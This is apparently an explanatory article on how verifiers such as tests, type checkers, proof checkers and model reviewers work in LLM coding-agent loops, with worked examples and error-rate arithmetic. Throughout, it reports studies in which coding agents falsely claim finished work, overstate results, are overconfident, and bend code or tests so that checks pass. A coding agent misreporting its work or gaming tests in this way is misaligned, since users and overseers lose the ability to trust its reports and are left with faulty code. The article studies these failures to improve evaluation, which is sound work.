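# Verifiers in LLM coding loops: tests, coverage and formal verification

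## What a verifier does in a coding loop

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that repeatedly edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Between edits, the agent usually checks its program with a verifier, which is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a program. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run, is a verifier because it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite is another verifier. It runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The most demanding verifiers are proof checkers, which accept a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification.

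When programmers test their own work, they see the code as well as the test result, and may notice that a passing program does something absurd. An agent can go through dozens of rounds of revising and testing code with nobody watching, and in that case the verifier largely determines the final program.

### One round of the loop

In Codex, the software around the model first sends it a prompt with its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

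The agent proposes a change to the code and runs the verifier like any other command. The verdict and the diagnostics (error messages, failing inputs, line numbers) reach the model as text in the next prompt, and the model either revises the program or stops. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the suite, read the errors, find the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the suite again. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from GitHub projects, and counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The figure ranged from 2 to 19 depending on the agent and the model.

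By default, the model itself decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* contrasts this with a goal-based loop, in which the user sets a condition in advance, such as a score of 90 or more on a web-page audit within five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it is not met. The guide recommends conditions that require little judgment, such as a number of tests passed. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that when the agent has no check to run, "looks done" is the only signal available, and the user has to find every mistake.

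### Feedback, acceptance and score

A verifier can do three jobs in a coding loop. Its diagnostics help the agent repair the program, its pass or fail result determines whether the work is finished, and it may also produce a score that shows whether the latest attempt is better than the last. One test suite often does all three, but a check can be good at one job and poor at another.

A bare "fail" is of limited use for repairing code. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists richer signals: stack traces, type errors, warnings from tools that analyse code without running it, and reports of lines that no test has run. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how much repair improves when a model is told where the problem is. Three Claude models tried to repair 31 planted violations of project rules in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. They worked either alone or with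 findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. The models could not compile or test anything themselves. With the findings, the share of runs producing a repair that compiled and kept the feature rose from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, from 46% to 90% for the middle one and from 45% to 93% for the largest.

Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents working alone had to find the violations as well as fix them, so better repair does not account for all of the gain. The gain was also concentrated in cases where the rule was not evident from the code. On defects visible in the code, the models alone already succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Feedback seems to help most when it contains information the model could not have worked out by reading.

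In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the diagnosis from the verdict. They trained a model, Arbiter, that reads a programming-contest problem and a candidate solution and returns a verdict, an explanation of the suspected fault and a small program that generates a failing input. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, then revised supplied solutions up to eight times. On the twelve hardest problems, its best versions averaged 39.1 points with Arbiter's verdict and explanation, compared with 35.5 with the official judge's verdict and score. Adding the failing-input generator did not consistently improve the scores. The margin is modest, and the comparison was not matched for computing effort.

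The form of a verifier's output also matters. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler early in 2026. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the environment around the agents. The test harness printed a few lines at most and sent the rest to log files. It put ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both.

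Feedback can also fail to help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the transcript contained the call and its error message. They repeated it word for word on 19% of items, up from 0% beforehand, mostly because they could copy the call's text. Strong models gain little because they leave little for feedback to fix. When Lin and colleagues barred Claude Code and Codex from running project code, the share of bugs fixed changed by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These agents finished with a single edit in more than half of the cases anyway.

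Deciding when to accept code is harder to get right. In the same study, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed attempts had passed the checks the agents chose to run before failing the official tests. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) notes that when a loop checks a program against a collection of scenarios, a pass certifies the program only on those scenarios. In that paper's loop, a second agent tries to add new scenarios, and the loop ends only when all the tests pass and no further scenario is needed. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* also separates the checks that run throughout the work from a final check, which a fresh instance of the model can perform without the assumptions that produced the code.

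A score is useful when a task is too long for a single pass-or-fail result. Carlini's agents could each work on a different failing test, and the pass rate rose to 99%. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which either worked or did not, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes until Carlini split the task into smaller checks. But an agent can also optimise for the score. A review by the software company Modular found design choices in the finished compiler that suggested the agents had optimised for passing tests instead of building general abstractions. One precaution is to compute a second score on material the agent cannot tune its code to. The experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gives the agent development scores during the run and computes held-out scores afterwards.

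### A notation for the loop

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, write the loop in one line. The agent revises a program P until

E(P, R, M) = pass.

E is the verifier, also called the evaluator. R is the recorded requirements for the program, which can range from a paragraph of prose to a formal specification. M is the assumed environment, meaning the inputs, workloads, machines and failures that the check takes into account. E returns a verdict and diagnostics. R may also include an objective, such as speed, which E measures and reports as a score. During one run of the loop, R, M and E stay fixed and only the program, P, changes.

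The formula does not include intent (I) or the real world in which the program will run (W). Intent is what the people responsible for the software want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. R may differ from I (a requirement gap) and M may differ from W (an environment gap), and nothing inside the loop reveals either difference.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A small Python function shows how a verdict can go wrong. It should return the largest number in a non-empty list.

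```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function keeps a running maximum in `best` and replaces it whenever it reaches a bigger number. For [5, 3, 7], `best` goes from 0 to 5, stays at 5, then becomes 7, and the function correctly returns 7. For [-2, -1], neither number exceeds the starting value of 0, so the function returns 0 instead of -1. The first line of the body should be `best = numbers[0]`.

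Suppose E consists of one test, which checks that the function returns 7 for [5, 3, 7]. Then E(P, R, M) = pass, the agent stops, and the bug remains. This is a false acceptance, which means that the verifier passes a program that violates intent. Krentsel and colleagues count a pass as a false acceptance if the program would violate intent under some relevant condition of use, even if that condition never arises. The fault here lies in the verifier, which did not enforce the requirement on every input. The requirement itself, "the largest number in a non-empty list", plainly covers negative numbers.

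In a false rejection, the opposite error, the verifier fails a program that satisfies intent. Suppose someone adds a test that expects 0 for an empty list, although nobody asked for code that handles empty lists. The corrected function fails the test because an empty list has no first element. The faulty function passes, so an agent that trusted the test would have a reason to put the bug back. Krentsel and colleagues note that the screening for SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench benchmark, removed tasks whose tests rejected valid fixes.

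Making a verifier stricter tends to make it accept fewer faulty programs but reject more correct ones. Deng and colleagues trained a version of Arbiter with an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs. On the harder contest problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final model. Which error is worse depends on the use. A false acceptance ends the loop with the fault still in place, while a false rejection wastes work, or discards a good program when the verifier is choosing among several.

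A single wrong answer on a legal input proves that a program is faulty, but a search that finds no wrong answers doesn't rule out faults on untested inputs.

### What compilers and type checkers establish

The verifiers that need the least computation check the program without running it. A compiler first checks syntax, which means whether the text is well-formed code. In many languages it also checks types. Each value has a type, such as integer or text, and the type checker rejects operations that mix types in ways the language forbids. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A model had converted a piece of text to a number and then passed that number to `parseInt`, a function that expects text. The syntax is valid, but the type checker rejects the code. In the paper's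 tests of open-weight models, 94% of compilation errors were failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors.

How much a compiler catches depends on the language. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 programs by seven models that failed either to compile or while running. Rust accounted for 23,416 of the compilation failures and Java for 6,996. Rust's compiler is stricter; for example, it enforces rules about which part of a program may use or release a piece of memory. Most of the models are small or old, so the counts are a poor guide to current agents. The study left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, because judging those requires reasoning about what the program was meant to do, which a compiler has no access to either.

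A type checker used as a gate in a loop is quick and gives specific messages. In *LACUNA* (2026), a system for Scala, a programmer leaves a hole in a program where a value of a known type belongs, and a model writes code to fill it. The code runs only if it passes the compiler's checks; otherwise the model gets the diagnostics and tries again. But a well-typed program can still be wrong. When Mündler and colleagues forced models to generate only well-typed code, compilation errors fell by more than half, but the number of correct programs in code-writing and code-translation tasks rose by just 3.5% to 5.5%.

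The function `largest` shows why. If it is declared to take a list of integers and return an integer, a type checker accepts it, since 0 and every element of the list are integers. If the first line were `best = "0"`, with the zero as text, the checker would reject the function before anyone ran it. The checker establishes that the result is an integer for every list of integers, including [-2, -1], but it doesn't check which integer the function returns.

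### Five kinds of verifier

Other verifiers check more of the intended behaviour, usually on fewer inputs, and require more from the people who use them. An agent can draft most of what the last column of the table lists, but a person still has to confirm that it matches intent. Coverage and mutation testing differ from the rest because they check the tests. Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that a test suite runs, and mutation testing counts how many deliberately altered copies of the program the suite detects. The formal specification in the last row is a statement of required behaviour that a machine can check, and its precondition is what the function may assume about its input.

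| Verifier | What a pass establishes | For which inputs | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | The code obeys the language's rules and its types fit together | All | Type declarations, where the language needs them |
| Example tests | The program gives the expected answers | Only those in the tests | Inputs and expected answers |
| Coverage and mutation testing | The tests run enough of the code, or detect enough altered copies; neither shows that the program is right | Only those in the tests | A test suite and a threshold |
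| Generated inputs | The search found no broken property and no disagreement with a reference program | Only those generated, often thousands | A description of legal inputs, and a property or a reference program |
| Proof | The program satisfies its formal specification | All that meet the precondition | The formal specification |

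## Why the model's own judgment is not enough, and how verifier errors add up

Current agents verify their own work poorly, although self-checking would be the easiest method to set up, since the agent's prompt already contains the request and the code. Agents catch some of their mistakes but also report success on much of the work that outside tests reject.

### False claims of completion

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 large programming tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. Each step started from the code the agent had left after the previous one, and tests hidden from the agent graded most of the results. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. In another 26%, it listed specific gaps but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

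The reports did carry some information. Steps that an agent reported as complete without reservations had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Reports from Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, were more informative. It failed 43% of its steps overall, but only 26% of those it reported as complete. Grok 4.7's reports were almost useless, because it failed 86% of its steps overall and 82% of those it reported as complete.

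Developers meet the same problem in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with logs of the agents' actions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the developer's pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) was unchanged. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a disputed claim. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked for an item-by-item recheck. The agent reported that 10 of 10 tasks were complete, but the developer's next message reported a missing database column.

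Coding agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed to have finished. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. A user can therefore act on a reported failure with some confidence but still needs to check a claim that everything works.

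If an agent misreads a requirement, the tests it writes contain the same misreading, and the faulty code passes them. In one of Zeng and colleagues' runs, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in a standard e-mail command to match a test it had written, although the text of the standard was in its workspace. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance that a submission was wrong. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests another reason agents miss their mistakes. In business software, a malformed request raises an error at once, but a bad business decision often raises none, and the agent in that study almost always reported success.

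Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no does not solve the problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models how likely it was that finished patches for 100 tasks were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average of 73% when 35% were correct, Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% were, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% when 27% were. The estimates also hardly separated good patches from bad ones, which subtracting a constant excess would not fix. Given one of each, the models rated the good patch higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More thinking may not help much either. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on average, and extra reasoning had virtually no effect on the error, but extra information reduced it.

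### Revision without outside feedback

Early self-correction methods had a model criticise and rewrite its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. Other methods had the model write tests and revise its code until it passed them. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the self-written tests in one such method, Reflexion, on a set of basic Python problems.

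Cuadron and Gupta measured how much an outside verdict helps current agents. They turned each of 280 stretches of history from real Python projects into a chain of 20 requests. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request, and nobody told it whether its work was right. An agent whose submission failed tests could still repair the fault while working on the next request. Without feedback, the ten agents repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests. When told once, without details, that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. A fresh start on the same code without that message did not help, so the improvement came from the verdict.

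Sending the message after every failed request raised the share of chains that ended with all tests passing from 51% to 59% on average. But the extra repair rounds also increased the share of chains in which a test that had passed later failed, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Training can teach some self-correction. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to reflect on its code and fix it without running anything. The model matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-5.1 on difficult benchmarks. The method mainly targets algorithmic faults within a single file, and nobody has shown that it works on software whose correctness can't be captured by unit tests. Without such training, repair can be largely accidental. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) asked models for a series of changes that should not have affected a program's behaviour, and the best model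 fixed 12.6% of its faulty programs in the process.

### When a model reviewer helps

A second model, or a second pass by the same one, can improve code considerably. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and then review solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and returned a final program.

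| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Much of the pattern comes from how many drafts were faulty to begin with. GPT-5.5 left 33 faulty programs to fix, while Claude left only 10, along with 106 working programs that a reviewer could break. A reviewer must therefore be more reluctant to make changes when the drafts are better.

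The best results for reviewers come from short programs with planted bugs. In Farrag (2026), *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the rates were 0.8% and 5.9%. For the buggy programs, 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. Some edits to correct programs introduced faults.

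Cuadron and Gupta got almost the opposite result. Their ten models reviewed correct and incorrect implementations that agents had produced during the chains, and were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The difference is probably due to the code under review. Farrag's programs were short and had planted bugs. Cuadron and Gupta's faulty code, like the code a reviewer sees in a coding loop, came from agents that had submitted it as finished, so one model had already missed each mistake.

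Better instructions help. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, using the logs of the agents' work. It caught 60% of them without further guidance and 87% with a guide to the common types. With the guide, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was correct. The share of failing patches rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%, at about twice the cost. Krentsel and colleagues point out that adding reviewers has a limit, because reviewers who all work from the same incomplete requirements can't be relied on to notice what is missing.

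### The reliability of accepted code

Two rates describe any verifier, including a model reviewer. Let s be the probability that it accepts a correct program and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Let p be the share of the agent's attempts that are correct.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts with p = 0.3, and the verifier has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. Of the 300 correct programs, the verifier accepts 285. Of the 700 wrong ones, it accepts 35. So 285 of the 320 accepted programs are correct, or 89%. In general, the correct share of accepted code is

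ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This share depends on p as well as on the verifier's error rates. When a task is so hard that only 1% of attempts are correct, most of the programs the same verifier accepts are wrong. The table keeps s at 0.95.

| Attempts that are correct (p) | Wrong programs accepted (f) | Accepted programs that are correct | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 89% | 3 |
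| 1% | 5% | 16% | 17 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 95 |

The odds that an accepted program is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the verifier multiplies the odds by 19. Halving f would double that factor, while raising s to 1 would increase it only to 20, so accepting wrong programs matters more here than rejecting correct ones.

The formula also applies to the agents' own claims of completion. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, 35% of steps were correct. Agents reported completion without reservations for 73% of the correct steps and 52% of the failed ones. Treating the report as a verifier gives s = 0.73 and f = 0.52, so it improves the odds that a step is correct by a factor of only 1.4. Of the steps reported as complete, 43% are correct, which agrees with the 57% failure rate given earlier. The factor is about 96 for Farrag's reviewers and at most 1.2 for the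 lenient reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study.

If the agent can try again, a low s mostly wastes time. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. Without a second attempt, false rejections do more harm. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed an agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model judging its patches. When the agent had one attempt per bug, discarding the patches the judge rejected cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

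Retrying doesn't improve the quality of what passes. Let A = ps + (1 − p)f be the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability that attempt number k is the first to pass and is also correct is (1 − A)^(k−1) × ps. Adding this up over all k gives ps/A, which is the same share as before. If the agent gives up after N attempts, the probability of ending with a correct program is

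(ps/A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

As Iyengar points out, this probability rises towards a ceiling of ps/A. In the second row of the table, 10 attempts give a correct program 7% of the time and 100 attempts give one 16% of the time, and further attempts add almost nothing. If the verifier had the same s but never accepted wrong code, 100 attempts would give a correct program about 61% of the time, and more attempts would raise that further.

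Errors also accumulate over a project. If an agent makes 20 successive changes and each accepted change has an 89% chance of being correct, the probability that all 20 are correct is 0.89^20, or about 10%. Raising that probability to 90% would require each accepted change to be correct 99.5% of the time. If 30% of proposed changes are correct and the verifier accepts 95% of those, the share of incorrect changes it accepts would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

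Cuadron and Gupta's chains behave much like this. On average, their agents completed 95% of individual requests. Raising that rate to the 20th power gives a prediction that 36% of chains would have no mistakes, and 39% had none. A larger share, 51%, ended with all tests passing because the agents repaired some of their earlier mistakes.

### Resampling and the limits of independence

Generating many attempts and keeping one that passes attracted a lot of interest after *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the chance of at least one correct answer keeps growing over thousands of samples. The paper also warned that software tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined how such errors affect the method. It used the few tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, as the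 verifier, and a much larger test suite for the same problems as the standard of correctness. For some weak models, the share of passing programs that were really correct was lower than a strong model's success rate on a single attempt, and no amount of resampling could close that gap.

They also found that accepted code got worse as the number of attempts grew, which seems to contradict the calculation above. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have p = 0.59 and half have p = 0.01, so that the average is 0.3. With one attempt per task, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, 89% of accepted programs are correct, as before. If the agent instead retries every task until something passes, 96% of accepted programs are correct for the easy tasks and 16% for the hard ones, so the overall share falls to 56%. The share for each task is the same as with one attempt, but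 retries add many more accepted programs for the hard tasks.

The best number of attempts can therefore be small even when computing is free. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting code does more good than harm only when more than 80% of accepted programs are correct. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted, and at high enough ratios it was zero.

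In a newer analysis, Iyengar found that f also depends on the model that writes the code. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A stronger model's accepted code can still be more reliable, because so few of its attempts are wrong. For example, if 5% of Vicuna-7B's attempts and 90% of GPT-4o's were correct, and the tests accepted all correct programs, then 78% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs and 97% of GPT-4o's would be correct. The models in this analysis are old, but the need to measure f again whenever the model changes should carry over to newer ones. Iyengar's method estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample and uses them to divide a budget between attempts and checks. It came within 0.8 percentage points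 of the best choice in hindsight.

Repeating a check helps only if its errors vary. A fixed test suite usually returns the same verdict on the same program every time. Judgments by different models vary more, but the models share many errors. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the ratio of the two rates, s/f, got slightly worse. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same procedure increased the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

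Different models also fail on the same tasks. On the mathematics problems, Iyengar found that combining two models added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent.

The retry formula assumes that attempts are made without feedback, whereas a coding agent reads the verdict and edits the same program. This usually raises p, since diagnostics guide the repair. But the agent keeps editing until the tests pass, so any remaining faults are ones the tests cannot detect, even if the agent does not try to game the tests.

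Earlier changes also affect later ones. In Zeng and colleagues' tasks, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that difference arises because hard steps tend to follow one another. Cuadron and Gupta controlled for difficulty by giving agents the same requests on the original developers' code, and found that an undetected mistake in the code agents were building on still raised the failure rate by 9 to 19 percentage points. When the agents' earlier code had passed the held-out tests, they did only 1 point worse on it, on average, than on the developers' code. It is therefore worth checking each change before the next one builds on it.

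### What makes a usable progress score

The share of tests passed can hide damage when it is used to score progress on a long task. In 23% to 43% of Cuadron and Gupta's runs, work on a later request broke a test that had passed before, usually one from the agent's own earlier work. A score that covers only the current request would miss this. A total over all tests can also hide it, since an edit that fixes three tests and breaks two raises the total by one. The agent should therefore see a separate list of tests that used to pass and now fail.

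Old tests need updating when requirements change. One task from Zeng and colleagues is to update an interpreter for the language Lua from version 5.2 to 5.3, which changes some numeric results on purpose. A test that still required the old results would reject correct code.

A score is also more useful if it shows the agent where to look. Cuadron and Gupta told two of the models only that verification had failed, repeating the message for up to eight rounds. The share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once repaired as many mistakes as about three rounds of the message alone.

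Easy items can inflate a partial score. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks asks for a program that works out the layout of web pages. A program that always gives "block" as an element's display type is right for most elements, so it would score well if each value counted separately. Their verifier gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. They also test each step's new requirements with cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that leaves the code unchanged gets no credit. For tasks that ask for faster code, the score is 1 if the output is still correct and the speed-up beats a reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

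Partial scores can make a project look closer to completion than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of runs. The step pass rate can guide the work, but the full completion rate is the measure for deciding whether a task is finished.

Some tasks don't have a good progress score yet. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. One component judges whether an approach is making progress and stops those that aren't. The system did well on small problems, but its early results on a benchmark from a real cryptography library were weak, and Tan concluded that work on that scale still needs better ways to measure progress.

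## Example tests as verifiers

A unit test is an example test of a single function or class. An integration test runs several parts together, such as a web form, the code that processes it and a database, so it can catch faults in the connections between them. A regression test checks that behaviour that already worked has not been broken by a change. Most regression tests start out as unit or integration tests that a team keeps running after every change.

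According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task in SWE-bench, the benchmark of real GitHub bugs, pairs a resolved bug report with tests from the pull request that resolved it. Some are new tests that fail on the old code and pass after the fix. The rest are regression tests, which pass both before and after it. The agent sees none of the tests, and its patch must pass them all. *TDAD* (2026) points out that leaderboards do not show regression results separately, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. In a study of 33,000 agent-written pull requests that *TDAD* cites, regressions and failed automatic checks were among the most common reasons for rejection.

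### Where the expected answers come from

Every test needs an oracle, which supplies either the correct output for an input or a rule for judging the output. For a small function, the best oracle is usually a person who works out the correct output from the requirement without looking at the code.

Working out answers by hand is slow, so programmers also take them from an older version of the program, from another program that does the same job, or from the current output of the code under test. Answers copied from the code under test can reveal later changes but not existing faults. If someone ran the faulty `largest` from the first section on [-2, -1] and saved the result, the test would expect 0 instead of -1. The faulty function would pass this test and the corrected one would fail it.

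### From a failing test to a repair

Here are two unit tests for `largest`, with answers taken from the requirement:

```python
def test_positive():
    assert largest([5, 3, 7]) == 7

def test_negative():
    assert largest([-2, -1]) == -1
```

The faulty function passes the first test. It would also pass a thousand more, as long as every list contained zero or a positive number. The second test fails, and pytest, a common Python test tool, prints something like this:

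```
>       assert largest([-2, -1]) == -1
E       assert 0 == -1
E        +  where 0 = largest([-2, -1])
```

The output contains the input, the actual answer and the expected answer. The 0 is not in the list, so it must come from the code, and the only 0 in the function is the starting value. An agent can find the faulty line from this message in one step. A failing integration test is usually harder to use, because the wrong number may appear on a web page, several functions away from the mistake.

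The agent could still make a poor repair, such as changing the starting value from 0 to -1000. Both tests would pass, but the function would return -1000 for [-5000, -2000]. The correct repair, `best = numbers[0]`, would pass the same tests, so the choice between the two depends on how accurately the model interprets the requirement.

In a large project, the choice of old tests also affects repair. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) replaced the default regression tests with a small set relevant to each bug. Two agents then resolved 8.0% and 9.4% more issues, in fewer steps and at lower cost.

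### How much wrong code passes

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, originally had only a few tests per problem. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which added more tests to make HumanEval+. According to *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), EvalPlus creates new inputs by altering existing ones in ways that suit their type, such as removing or repeating a random item in a list. This produces many tests with little effort, but not necessarily the ones needed to expose a fault. Removing or repeating items in [5, 3, 7] would never expose the fault in `largest`, because every item would still be positive.

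An appendix to *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) compares the two suites. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and a compiler translated the results into Python. Of the 1,640 attempts, 1,519 (92.6%) passed the original tests and 1,270 (77.4%) passed the enlarged suite. At least 249 (16%) of the programs that passed the original tests were therefore wrong. The proof checker had accepted nearly all of the code, but most of it had no formal statement of what the right answer was.

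These counts give a rough value for f, the share of wrong programs that a verifier accepts. If passing the enlarged suite means a program is correct, 370 attempts were wrong and the original tests accepted 249 of them, so f is about 0.67, roughly twice the value Iyengar found for GPT-4o on the same tests. Even if the original tests accepted every correct program, a pass would multiply the odds of correctness by only 1.5.

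The translation from Dafny may account for part of the difference. At least one of the ten attempts passed the original tests on 97.0% of problems, but only 84.8% with the enlarged suite. That gap is 20 problems, which at ten attempts each could account for up to 200 of the 249 wrong programs. Errors could cluster this way if the translation repeated a fault or the model misread a requirement every time. The value of f might be quite different for Python that the model writes directly.

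Extending the tests of a real project is harder, since a new test has to go in the right file and set up everything the code depends on. For SWE-bench, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the bug report and the existing tests, choose the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, and write the tests. Their system, UTBoost, then ran the new tests on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

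One task was to fix a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python plotting library, so that it could handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The project's test covered only a case where both inputs had missing values. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

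UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that 93 developers had already screened. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those 26 tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, another subset, 23 of 300 tasks had inadequate tests, and 170 of the 599 patches that had passed on them (28.4%) were wrong. These rates are higher than the rate for a whole benchmark because they cover only tasks with known weaknesses. But UTBoost misses faults that its generated tests do not trigger, and it works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed.

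The scripts that SWE-bench uses to extract each test's name and result from a log were also faulty. When Django, a web framework, printed a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next, the script mistook the description for the name. Correcting such errors changed the list of required tests for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches. After all the corrections, the leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, because 7 of its 275 accepted patches were wrong.

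Some tests do not check the property that a change is supposed to improve. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents tried to make code faster or more efficient. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers re-ran 30 changes that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, but their tests could not have shown which ones did. Nearly half of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

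### Whether maintainers would merge the code

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, expect more of a patch than correct output. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review in two studies. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without further work. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one got the main functionality wrong. METR estimated that a passing patch needed 26 more minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

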